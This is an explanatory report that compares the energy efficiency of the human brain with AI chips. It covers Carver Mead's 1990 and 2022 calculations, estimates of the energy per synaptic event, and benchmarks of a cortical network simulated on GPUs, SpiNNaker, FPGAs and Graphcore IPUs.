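# How Much of the Brain's Efficiency Comes from Its Hardware and How Much from Its Algorithms

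## The brain's efficiency advantage and the terms needed to divide it

The human brain supports perception, memory, language and movement on about 20 watts. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match people at some of the same work, but they draw far more power and need far more data to learn. Possible causes are the physical material (living cells or silicon transistors), the procedures that brains and machines carry out, the way their parts connect, and how much each learns from a given experience. Engineers have tried to divide the gap among such causes since at least 1990, when Carver Mead, a founder of brain-inspired chip design, published an early attempt. The answer bears on whether future gains in AI will come mainly from better chips or from better software.

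### Neurons, chips and watts

A joule is about the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, and a watt is one joule per second. An adult brain uses about 400 kilocalories of food energy a day, which *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* converts to about 20 watts. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts the brain's share of the body's resting energy use at 20%. A resting adult uses something like 100 watts, so this also gives about 20 watts for the brain.

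The brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron spends energy pumping ions across its membrane, which often keeps the inside about 60 millivolts below the outside (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026, *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*). When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing pulse that runs down its output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, its junctions with other cells. At most synapses, the first cell releases a chemical that raises or lowers the voltage of the next. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience. Most neuroscientists think these strengths store long-term memory. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses and an average firing rate of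 0.7 spikes per second.

Artificial neural networks copy the basic structure of the brain's networks but leave out most of the biology. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a value. A weight corresponds to the strength of a synapse. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights and sometimes more than a trillion. They mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the network performs well. Inference is the use of the trained network, for example to answer a question. Brains don't separate training from inference, since a person can learn something while using what they already know.

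### Three quantities under one name

People who call the brain more efficient may mean that it uses less energy per elementary step, less energy per completed task, or less energy and data to learn. The brain's advantage differs greatly across these measures.

When chips are compared with the brain on energy per operation, a chip's operation is usually a multiply-accumulate, which is one multiplication plus one addition. The nearest equivalent in the brain is a synaptic event, which is one spike arriving at one synapse. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses by the firing rate, divides by the brain's 20 watts, and gets between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic events per joule, or 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules per event (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). Most of the 170 AI chips and systems in the comparison perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that work with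 4-bit or 8-bit numbers match or exceed that figure.

By another estimate, computers are nowhere near matching the brain's efficiency. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) puts the brain at 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 40,000 trillion per joule, which is more than a thousand times the top of Olin-Ammentorp's range. The two estimates differ in what they count. The spike statistics and the 10¹⁸ figure can both be right only if each synaptic event does the work of more than a thousand ordinary arithmetic steps. That is possible, because synapses and the branches they sit on do more than multiply. But Chiel and colleagues point out that nobody has established a biological equivalent of the FLOP, the floating-point operation engineers use to measure computing work. Scaling up from a well-studied part of the brain does not settle the question either. A report for Open Philanthropy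 gives such estimates less weight, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain and partly because it is unclear what the relevant part of the visual cortex is doing.

Energy per task avoids that problem but has others. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules a word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs and found that the models used distinctly less. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* reports that a live conversation with a system like ChatGPT takes at least 100 times the power of a whole brain. These findings can both be true because the 100-fold figure is the power an array of GPUs draws at a given moment, and the array can serve many people at once. The joules-per-word figure divides that power by everything the GPUs produce. It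 is low only when they process many requests together (batching), whereas the brain uses 6 joules a word while holding a single conversation.

The comparison also depends on how much of the brain's power is counted. Olin-Ammentorp counts all 20 watts, reasoning that a speaker cannot switch off the rest of the brain. The Transmitter argues that conversation uses only a small fraction of the brain's energy, so counting all of it understates the brain's advantage. Jamadar and colleagues' conclusion that goal-directed thinking uses only about 5% more energy than rest gives some support to both views. If only that extra watt is counted, a word takes 0.3 joules, a twentieth of the figure for all 20 watts, which could give people the advantage again.

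The choice of task matters about as much. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured energy use on B200 GPUs and found that a response to a problem-solving prompt took 4,625 joules on average, 25 times as much as a reply in ordinary conversation. A brain uses 4,625 joules in a little under four minutes, so a person who takes longer than that to solve the same problem equally well uses more energy than the model. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only when the system boundary and the accounting rules are explicit.

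For learning, the brain's lead is large on any of these rules. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the product of a National Science Foundation workshop, put the electricity for training a frontier language model at around 50 gigawatt-hours, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates 310 for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI. A brain running at 20 watts for 25 years uses about 4.4 megawatt-hours, smaller by factors of roughly 11,000 and 70,000. Olin-Ammentorp charges the human learner for the whole body at 100 watts, and 25 years of life then come to about as much as training a model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The data gap runs the same way: by the estimates that The Transmitter cites, GPT-4 consumed dozens of terabytes of text, many orders of magnitude more than a toddler needs in order to speak.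 (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

These ratios omit factors on both sides. One trained model can serve millions of users, while a person's schooling benefits only that person. The child's 25 years exclude the evolution that shaped the brain before birth, whereas the model starts from random numbers.

### Substrate, architecture and algorithm

The terms substrate, architecture and algorithm divide these gaps more precisely than "hardware" and "software", because much of what distinguishes a brain from a GPU is the way its parts connect. The substrate is the physical material and devices that do the computing, such as ion channels and synapses in a brain or transistors and wires in a chip. The architecture is the arrangement of units, memory and connections in a network or a chip. The algorithm is the procedure, including the learning rule, regardless of what it runs on. A rough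 way to tell the three apart is to ask what an engineer could change in one while leaving the other two alone.

This test is hard to apply to a synapse because storage and arithmetic happen in the same place. A synapse's strength depends on physical features such as the size of the receiving structure and the amount of transmitter released, and these features both store a memory and scale each arriving signal. A GPU keeps most of its weights in separate memory, and moving them to the arithmetic circuits takes a lot of energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives about 20 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules (billionths) for fetching them from memory, some 64,000 times as much.

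Zador and colleagues say the root cause of AI's inefficiency is architectural, and they name the separation of memory from arithmetic first. This separation is only partly architectural. An engineer can put memory beside arithmetic on a silicon chip without changing the transistors, so this report counts their placement as architecture. But a synapse is a single device that stores a number in its physical state and multiplies by that number when it passes a signal on. Conventional on-chip memory uses six transistors to store one bit, and multiplying takes more. The synapse's ability to do both is therefore counted as part of the substrate.

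The brain's arrangement eliminates the transport of weights but not of spikes, so Zador and colleagues overstate its advantage when they write that it eliminates the energy used for data transport. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) calculated how much energy the remaining communication uses.

Low-precision arithmetic is harder to classify as a hardware or an algorithmic gain. Multiplying numbers with more bits takes more energy. Scientific programs commonly use 64 bits, while engineers can now store each of a language model's weights in 4. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts 4-bit AI inference two to three orders of magnitude ahead of 64-bit scientific computing in efficiency, and the highest estimates for the brain up to two orders of magnitude ahead of 4-bit inference. The comparison somewhat overstates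 the saving from low precision, because it sets a peak rate for low precision against a sustained rate for high precision, but the saving is still large.

The substrate contributes little to the saving from low-precision arithmetic, since 4-bit and 64-bit multiplication can run on the same transistors. The saving depends on chip architecture, because a 4-bit multiplier is a smaller circuit, and on the algorithm, because the network must give good answers with such coarse weights. A 4-bit network on a chip that has only 64-bit multipliers still uses the energy of a 64-bit multiplication, and a 4-bit chip is useless to a program that needs fine distinctions. This is an interaction, a part of the gap that depends on which algorithm runs on which hardware and belongs to neither alone. Biology may have arrived at a similar precision, since Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that a synapse's strength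 carries about 4.7 bits.

### The energy of learning as a product

A simple identity connects the different gaps:

**energy to learn a skill = (examples needed × operations per example × energy per operation) + overhead**

Energy per operation includes the energy used to move the data that the operation needs. Energy per task is energy per operation times the number of operations in the task, plus overhead. Multiplying by the number of examples as well gives the energy of learning. Multiplying these terms is reasonable for machines because the electricity that chips and data centres need is roughly proportional to the computing they do, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* It fits brains less well because there is no agreed count of operations, and no natural unit for an "example" when a child watches a dog cross a garden for a minute.

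Overhead is energy used for anything other than the operations themselves. Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind, reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. SiliconANGLE's *AI's power drain* (2025) attributes 58% of that to Google's AI chips. The total also covers idle chips and equipment such as cooling, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025). Training has overhead too. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 assumes 246 million H100 hours and works out to about 1.3 kilowatt-hours for each, although an H100 itself draws only hundreds of watts.

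How much of the brain's energy use counts as overhead depends on how overhead is defined. In grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most synapses, Jamadar and colleagues attribute 70% of the energy to signalling and the rest to maintaining the resting voltage and to cell upkeep. In white matter, the long-distance wiring, they attribute only 18% to signalling. But a neuron cannot fire without its resting voltage, so the energy used to maintain that voltage could equally be counted as part of the operations.

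Each proposed source of the brain's advantage acts mainly on one or two of the factors.

| Proposed source | Kind | Factor it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of the device | Substrate | Energy per operation |
| Memory beside computation | Chip architecture, or substrate in a synapse | Energy per operation |
| Low precision | Interaction of algorithm and chip | Energy per operation |
| Sparse activity (few units work at any moment) | Algorithm, on a chip that can skip idle units | Operations per example |
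| Local learning rules (each connection changes using only signals present there) | Algorithm | Operations per example, and energy per operation through less data movement |
| Innate structure and better use of experience | Algorithm and network architecture | Examples needed |
| Neuromorphic processors (chips that copy features of nervous systems) | Substrate or chip architecture, with a matching algorithm | Energy per operation and operations per example |
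| Event-based sensors (pixels that report only changes) | Substrate and architecture of the sensor | Operations per example |

Running one fixed network on several kinds of hardware is a way to test where efficiency comes from, not a source of efficiency itself. It keeps the examples the same and the operations as nearly the same as possible, so the remaining difference in energy use reflects energy per operation and overhead.

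Those who think the advantage is mostly hardware point to energy per operation. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* takes an extreme version of this view, modeling a brain that computes and communicates using only 1.26 times the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing information. It puts modern computers a billion times above their own Landauer limit. The brain estimate is hard to reconcile with Levy and Calvert, who find that a neuron's computation falls short of the physical ideal by a factor of 10⁸.

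The argument that the brain's efficiency comes mostly from its algorithms rests on how many examples it learns from and how many operations it uses on each. Olin-Ammentorp comes close to this view, projecting that within about a decade a digital multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic event, while the gap between brains and digital hardware in the energy needed for learning would remain extreme. However, the same review attributes much of that gap to the energy used by memory.

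Zador and colleagues want engineers to design hardware and algorithms together around sparsity, because GPUs are very good at dense computation but poorly suited to sparse networks. They treat the contributions of hardware and algorithms as inseparable. If that is right, the share each appears to contribute depends on which one changes first.

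## Energy per operation: Carver Mead's division of the gap and the same sum today

In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Carver Mead tried to divide the efficiency gap between computers and the brain into factors. He began with energy per operation, the factor that seems most purely a matter of hardware. A typical microprocessor of the time did about 10 million operations a second on 1 watt, or about 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. The complete computer, with its circuit boards, fans and power supply, used about 100 times more. For the brain, Mead assumed 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving ten pulses a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ synaptic operations a second. He put the brain's power at a few watts and rounded the result to 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, which made the brain a billion times more efficient than the chip.

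Mead then estimated how much of the gap better manufacturing could close. The smallest transistors in 1990 were about a micrometre across. He expected them to shrink to a tenth of that size in ten years, and thought that much smaller devices would not work. A hundred times as many transistors would fit on the same area, and he expected the energy per operation to fall by a similar factor, to 10⁻⁹ joules. The brain would still use ten million times less energy per operation, and a digital machine working at the brain's rate would draw 10 megawatts.

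Mead rejected one argument for living tissue being a better material for computing, the claim that nerve membranes are efficient because they work with single molecules. Membranes change their conductance by opening and closing large populations of ion channels, much as a transistor uses large populations of electrons. Charging the gate of one transistor, the terminal that turns it on and off, took about 10⁻¹³ joules in 1990, and he expected this to fall to 10⁻¹⁵ by 2000, only ten times his figure for a synaptic operation.

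The billionfold gap is the product of two factors. A transistor used 1,000 times more energy than a synaptic operation, and a chip's operation used a million times more energy than a transistor. Smaller transistors would reduce the first factor 100-fold, to 10, but leave the second unchanged. Mead concluded that most of the disparity came from the way computers use their devices rather than from the devices themselves.

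### Where the factor of a million went

Mead traced the factor of a million to two causes. Wires account for a factor of about 100. To send a 1, a circuit must charge the wire as well as the gate at the end of it, and the wire takes almost all of the charge. The remaining factor of 10,000 is the number of transistors a chip typically switched to complete one operation.

Mead's remedy for the wires was to make algorithms more local, so that chips do not have to carry data long distances. Digital chips that worked this way had already cut power by a factor of 10 to 100. The factor of 10,000 is harder to recover because it comes from using transistors only as switches and building multiplication from thousands of AND and OR gates. But over many orders of magnitude, a transistor's current rises exponentially with the voltage on its gate. The current through a nerve membrane's channels follows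 the same kind of curve, because in both cases the voltage controls the height of an energy barrier that charges must cross. Addition needs no gates, since currents that flow into one wire add up. Mead's group had used these effects to build a silicon retina, a chip that imitates the first stage of vision.

Very little of Mead's factor of a million comes from the substrate, because the same silicon could work either way. The part due to wires depends on chip architecture and on algorithms that keep data local, and the factor of 10,000 depends on how circuit designers represent numbers.

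Some of the 10,000 transistors are not waste, because they provide precision. A digital multiplication gives the same answer every time, to as many bits as the designer wants. An analog one, which represents numbers as continuous voltages or currents, gives an approximate answer that varies with noise and with small differences between transistors. A digital design can do without some of the 10,000 by using fewer bits, as AI chips have since done.

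### What Mead changed in 2022

Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, repeated the calculation for servers of about 2010 and found larger losses. Wires now increased energy use by a factor of more than 1,000 instead of 100, because so few signals stay near where they originate. Signals that leave the chip for a circuit board use at least 1,000 times more energy again. For the transistors, he replaced his earlier figure of 10,000 with an Intel research group's figure of about a million transistors per core for floating-point arithmetic in modern processors. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 1990 figure counted the transistors that switch for one operation, while the new one counts all those present in circuits that do several operations at once.

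Mead also raised his estimate of the energy engineers had saved by keeping data local, from a factor of 10 to 100 to a factor of 10 to 1,000. His best example is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks. Its multiply-accumulate units sit side by side and pass data only to their neighbours. Google claimed 30 to 80 times more operations per joule than contemporary general-purpose processors and GPUs. AI companies therefore reduced the energy spent sending data along wires without using analog circuits or copying neurons.

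To see what remained, Mead compared digital and analog designs for a network of 10¹² weights, in 400 layers of 50,000 units. For the digital design he used published figures for a chip that does 4-bit arithmetic. One pass through the network would take 0.05 joules if the chip stored all the weights, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per weight, including the energy to move the weight to the multiplier. Keeping the weights on separate memory chips would raise the power by a factor of 10 to 100.

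In the analog design, each weight is stored as an electric charge trapped on a single transistor. The input arrives as a voltage, the current through the transistor is roughly the product of the input and the weight, and a shared wire adds the currents. Almost all the energy goes to the circuits between layers that turn the summed currents back into voltages, and the network needs only 20 million of these circuits for its 10¹² weights. Mead estimated that the analog chip could use 10,000 times less power than the digital one.

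Nobody had built such a chip at that scale, so the 10,000 is a projection, and Mead listed several reasons why it might not hold. Noise builds up from layer to layer unless a circuit restores the signal. Tiny transistors vary more from one to the next than large ones do. Programming the chip means reading and adjusting each weight repeatedly until it is right. The best small-scale evidence he cited was a programmable analog array from 2011, which could run inference tasks on 1,000 times less energy than the best digital hardware of the time.

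### The same sum with current figures

The brain's side of Mead's 1990 calculation needs correcting first, because he assumed ten pulses a second at each synapse, which is more than the brain's energy supply allows. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) calculates that an average of more than 3.1 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. It also cites an estimate of 10⁻¹⁴ joules per synaptic transmission, at which Mead's 10¹⁶ operations a second would need 100 watts.

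Rounding Olin-Ammentorp's firing rate up to one spike a second gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. At 20 watts, the brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each event, which is 200 to 2,000 times Mead's 10⁻¹⁶. The lower firing rate accounts for a factor of 10, the higher wattage for about 20, and the range in the synapse count for up to another 10.

On these figures, a 1990 microprocessor used 500,000 to 5 million times as much energy per operation as the brain, far less than a billion times. The correction strengthens Mead's main conclusion, because a 1990 transistor, at 10⁻¹³ joules, already used about as much energy as a synaptic event.

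Counting the molecules of ATP that cells break down for energy gives a similar answer. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) estimates that a synaptic event uses 160,000 of these molecules, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. This covers only the event itself, whereas dividing the brain's 20 watts by the number of events per second also counts the energy used for spikes and cell upkeep. If there are only 10¹⁴ events a second, the events themselves use 2.6 of the 20 watts.

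For the chip, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, use about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, or 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. They don't state the precision, but it must be low. *Analog Computing for the 21st Century* (2023) reports 5.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule for the Frontier supercomputer on a standard 64-bit benchmark. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives a saving of two to three orders of magnitude for 4-bit inference, which would raise Frontier's figure to between 5 × 10¹² and 5 × 10¹³. Most of the chips in Olin-Ammentorp's comparison fall well short of 10¹³, so using that figure favors the machines.

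An AI chip uses 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is within the brain's range of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per synaptic event. Mead's 4-bit design is also within that range, at 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, but only if the weights stay on the chip. Using separate memory chips raises the energy to between 5 × 10⁻¹³ and 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, which is 2.5 to 250 times that of a synaptic event. Any advantage the brain still has in energy per operation seems to come mostly from where it stores its weights.

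Today's AI chips also use 10,000 times less energy per operation than the 10⁻⁹ joules that Mead thought was the best digital technology could reach. Mead was right that the waste lay in how engineers used transistors, but most of the progress since 1990 has come from shrinking the transistors rather than using them differently. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives about 10⁻¹⁷ joules as the switching energy in a modern computer, which is 10,000 times less than a transistor needed in 1990 and 100 times less than Mead's forecast for 2000. Over the same period, the ratio of the energy per operation to the energy per switch fell from a million to about 10,000, partly because of lower precision.

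This complicates a claim made by Stanford's neuromorphic chip laboratory. Its web page *Our Technology* credits Mead with foreseeing in 1990 that one instruction on a modern computer would take ten million times the energy of one synaptic activation. That ratio rests on his figure of 10⁻¹⁶ joules for the brain, and it applies to whole instructions, which involve much more than arithmetic, rather than to multiplications on an AI chip.

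### How many FLOPs a synaptic event is worth

All of these comparisons treat one synaptic event as equal to one FLOP. Other estimates of the brain's computing rate are higher. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* assumes 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, and *Analog Computing for the 21st Century* assumes 3.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second on 20 watts. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second, these rates imply between 10 and 380 FLOPs per event. The table compares each estimate with a chip that uses 10⁻¹³ joules per operation.

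| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Power | Energy per operation | Chip's energy per operation relative to the brain's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ synapses, 1 spike a second | 10¹⁴ | 20 W | 2 × 10⁻¹³ J | 0.5 times |
| 10¹⁵ synapses, 1 spike a second | 10¹⁵ | 20 W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 5 times |
| 10¹⁵ synapses at the 3.1-spike ceiling in *Energetics of the brain and AI* | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 20 W | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | 15 times |
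| *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* | 10¹⁶ | 10 W | 10⁻¹⁵ J | 100 times |
| *Analog Computing for the 21st Century* | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 20 W | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 190 times |
| Mead, 1990 | 10¹⁶ | about 1 W | 10⁻¹⁶ J | 1,000 times |

Uncertainty about the synapse count and the firing rate changes the result by a factor of about 30, and the number of FLOPs counted per synaptic event can change it much more. At 20 watts, the 10¹⁸ operations a second in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* would make the chip about 5,000 times less efficient than the brain. In *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, Hasler and Marr (2013) put biology eight to nine orders of magnitude above the limit they expected for digital efficiency. That figure cannot come from counting each synaptic event as one FLOP, because a chip 10⁸ times less efficient than a 10⁻¹³-joule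 event would use 10⁻⁵ joules per operation, 100 times what Mead's microprocessor used in 1990.

The case for a high exchange rate is that simulating a synapse and the branch it sits on takes many FLOPs. But simulating the physics of a single transistor also takes many FLOPs, and nobody counts a transistor as performing them. The exchange rate could even be below one, because synapses are noisy and many of them often release no transmitter when a spike arrives, so an event might do less useful work than an 8-bit multiplication.

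The gap also depends on which machine operation is counted. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* divides the energy used to train BERT, an early Google language model, by the number of weight changes and gets 10⁻¹⁰ joules for each, roughly 4,000 times its figure for a synaptic event. Each weight change requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, while a synaptic event only passes on a signal.

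Even if we agreed on how many FLOP a synaptic event is worth, we would still have to work out how many operations a task needs. Davidson and colleagues, in what they call a rough research note, estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 30 years that is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or one FLOP per synaptic event at the high synapse count. They compare this with 10²⁹ FLOP, their early-2025 projection for training OpenAI's GPT-6. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, that training would take 10¹⁶ joules, while a 20-watt brain uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ joules in 30 years. The machine would therefore use about 500,000 times as much energy as the brain, because it would use 5 times as much per operation and perform 100,000 times as many operations.

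Now suppose that each synaptic event is worth 100 FLOPs. The brain's energy per FLOP falls a hundredfold, so the machine's disadvantage per operation rises from 5 to 500. The brain's lifetime total rises to 10²⁶ FLOP, so the machine's disadvantage in the number of operations falls from 100,000 to 1,000. The product is still 500,000. Changing the assumed number of FLOPs per synaptic event moves a factor of 100 from the apparent software gap to the apparent hardware gap, although nothing about the brain or the chip has changed.

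## The same neural network run on different hardware

Running the same network on different machines avoids having to convert synaptic events into FLOPs. Any difference in energy use then comes from the machines and the programs that run the network on them.

### One square millimetre of cortex

The usual test network is a model by Potjans and Diesmann of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. It has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, with wiring statistics taken from rats and cats. Its neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a very simple kind with little more than a firing threshold and a voltage that drifts back to rest between inputs. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, count about 2.47 million spikes in ten seconds of activity. Each spike reaches about 3,880 synapses, which makes about 9.6 billion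 synaptic events.

A smaller model would be easier to run but less informative. According to van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, a network must be at least this large to have both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic chance that any two neurons connect.

To get the energy per synaptic event, engineers divide the energy a machine uses while the network runs by the number of synaptic events. They leave out the energy used to build and load the network. They also check accuracy, because a simulation can save time and energy by being less accurate. Firing rates, the irregularity of the spikes and the correlations between neurons all have to match a reference run. Individual spikes don't have to match, because they differ even between reference runs that use different random numbers.

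### The cost of a simulated synaptic event

The early results are out of date, but they show how much efficiency depends on the program. Van Albada and colleagues compared a cluster of Intel servers with SpiNNaker, a University of Manchester machine that links many small, low-power processors through a network made for sending spikes. The cluster used 5.8 microjoules (millionths of a joule) per synaptic event at its most efficient setting, and SpiNNaker used 5.9. SpiNNaker's designers had planned for time steps of 1 millisecond and about 1,000 synapses per neuron. The cortical model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds and has closer to 10,000 synapses per neuron, counting outside inputs. SpiNNaker therefore ran 20 times slower than real time and drew power throughout.

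A year later, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) ran the same model on the same type of chip with reorganised software (*Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*). The simulation kept up with real time and used about 0.6 microjoules per synaptic event, a tenth of the earlier figure. SpiNNaker had used only 0.02 and 0.11 microjoules per event on earlier networks that suited the chip better. The energy per event on one kind of chip varied by a factor of almost 300, depending on the network and the software.

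Ordinary hardware improved as well. Knight and Nowotny (2018), in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, found that GPUs needed up to 14 times less energy than either of the 2018 systems. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) then got the model running faster than real time on conventional processors. Most recently, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, used four of Graphcore's intelligence processing units (IPUs), AI chips that give each core its own fast memory. The table also includes field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture.

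| Year | Hardware | Energy per synaptic event (nanojoules) | Seconds to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cluster of Intel servers | 5,800 | 4.6 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 5,900 | 20 |
| 2018 | Nvidia V100 GPU | 470 | 1.8 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, new software | 601 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | One AMD server | 330 | 0.67 |
| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 74 | 0.27 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGA boards | 48 | 0.05 |
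| 2024 | One FPGA | 9 to 21 | 0.79 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore IPUs | 13 | 0.044 |

Senk and colleagues cite 19 to 760 femtojoules per synaptic event for living cortex. Most estimates made by dividing the brain's 20 watts by its rate of synaptic events fall within that range. The IPUs used 13 nanojoules per event, 17,000 to 690,000 times as much. They used 12.6 joules to simulate 77,000 simplified neurons for one second, more than half of what a whole human brain uses in a second.

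Part of the improvement since 2018 comes from how the studies measured power. Schöfmann and colleagues warn that they included different parts of the hardware. The IPU figure covers only the chips, the 48 nanojoules for the FPGA boards include external memory, and the 2018 cluster figure includes a network switch. The lowest figure, 9 nanojoules, is an estimate for the logic fabric of a single FPGA. *Binary Associative Memories as a Benchmark for Spiking Neuromorphic Hardware* rejects energy per event as a measure, because neurons are at or near rest most of the time and the result then mostly reflects the power a machine draws when idle.

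Even so, the gap is too large to come from arithmetic. At 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, an AI chip could do 130,000 operations with the energy the IPUs use for one synaptic event. Delivering a spike to a synapse takes little more than reading a weight and adding it to a running total. But spikes come at irregular times and their targets are scattered across memory, so processors spend most of their time waiting for data. The IPUs avoid slow external memory, but their cores still have to wait for one another. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that a thread, one of the parallel streams of work on a core, handles 2.7 active synapses per time step on average, while the busiest thread handles about 18. No core can go on until the busiest thread finishes.

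Silicon that roughly matches the brain's efficiency on dense, regular multiplication is thus at least ten thousand times less efficient when it runs a network like the brain's. Most of that gap reflects how poorly general-purpose chips handle irregular spikes rather than the limits of transistors themselves.

### Chips built for spikes

Chips designed around spikes use much less energy. *Power, Energy and Speed of Embedded and Server Multi-Cores (2015)* gives 26 picojoules per synaptic event for IBM's TrueNorth chip, against 5.7 microjoules for an Intel processor running Compass, a program that simulates TrueNorth. The Intel processor therefore uses about 220,000 times as much energy per event, though both machines are silicon. TrueNorth still uses 34 to 1,400 times as much as living cortex. It saves energy partly by restricting the precision of its weights, the delays between neurons and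 the kinds of neuron it can run, so the cortical model would have to be changed to run on it.

In July 2026, Nourse and Quinn made a similar comparison with SpiNNaker2, the successor to SpiNNaker, in *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*. Their network is far smaller than the cortical model. Its core is a ring of neurons in which only one fires at a time, and other neurons move the activity around it. The position of the active neuron gives an angle and another group of neurons sets a distance, so the network can trace a path for a robot to follow.

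For 150 time steps, SpiNNaker2 used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules, depending on the size of the ring. An Intel desktop processor used 2.1 to 2.6 joules, and an Nvidia RTX 4070 GPU used 15 to 18 joules. In a check of the neuron model, the chip's spikes and voltages matched the simulation step for step. The processor therefore used at least 2,600 times as much energy as the chip to produce the same dynamics, and the GPU used at least 18,000 times as much.

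Much of that advantage probably comes from the software on the other machines. The GPU took 2.4 milliseconds per step whether the ring had 4 neurons or 512, which suggests that the time went to the fixed cost of starting each step. With optimised code, the RTX 4090 in the table advances all 77,169 neurons of the cortical model by one step in about 27 microseconds, some 90 times faster. Nourse and Quinn acknowledge that they did not fully optimise the code for each machine, though they expect the chip's advantage to persist. They also estimated the chip's energy use indirectly, by measuring the total for loading, running and unloading, then assigning running a share in proportion to its time. If the chip draws more power when it runs than when it loads, this understates the energy of the run.

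The ranking reverses when the energy for setup and readout is included. Setting up the network on SpiNNaker2 and reading out the results took 10 to 100 times as much energy as the same steps on the processor or the GPU. These steps dominated the total because the network ran on the chip for less than 2 milliseconds. A robot controller that loads once and runs for hours would use much less of its energy on loading, though this is a forecast. The chip also has to store its input spikes in advance, so the largest possible ring shrinks from 524 neurons for a 150-step run to 35 for a 5,000-step run, which still takes well under a second.

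The cortical benchmark also leaves out initialisation and loading. Knight and Nowotny report that the model took 10 hours to initialise and load onto the original SpiNNaker, which van Albada and colleagues used to simulate ten seconds of activity. Brains have no separate loading step, because they grow and adjust their connections in place.

### A calculator's algorithm on neurons

The test also works in reverse, with a digital algorithm running on neurons. Long multiplication is a fixed sequence of steps on digits, which children learn at school and electronic circuits carry out in a similar form. If a person needs a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, their brain uses 1,200 joules at 20 watts, or 60 joules if we count only the extra watt for goal-directed thinking. A pocket calculator that draws a thousandth of a watt and answers within a second uses at most a thousandth of a joule,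 at least 60,000 times less than the person.

*Energetics of the brain and AI* gives a more extreme case, adding up a thousand numbers. A person needs about an hour, during which a brain running at 20 watts uses 72,000 joules. A computer finishes in microseconds and uses about 25 microjoules, based on the report's 2016 average of 25 nanojoules per operation. The computer therefore uses about three billion times less energy.

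People arguing online about the brain's efficiency have drawn opposite lessons from the calculator. Some judge hardware by energy per elementary step and say the calculator has no bearing on it. Others judge by energy per task. Neurons could be almost as efficient as physics allows and a brain would still use more energy than a calculator to multiply, because the calculator has circuits for multiplying and the brain has to imitate them with a vast number of spikes.

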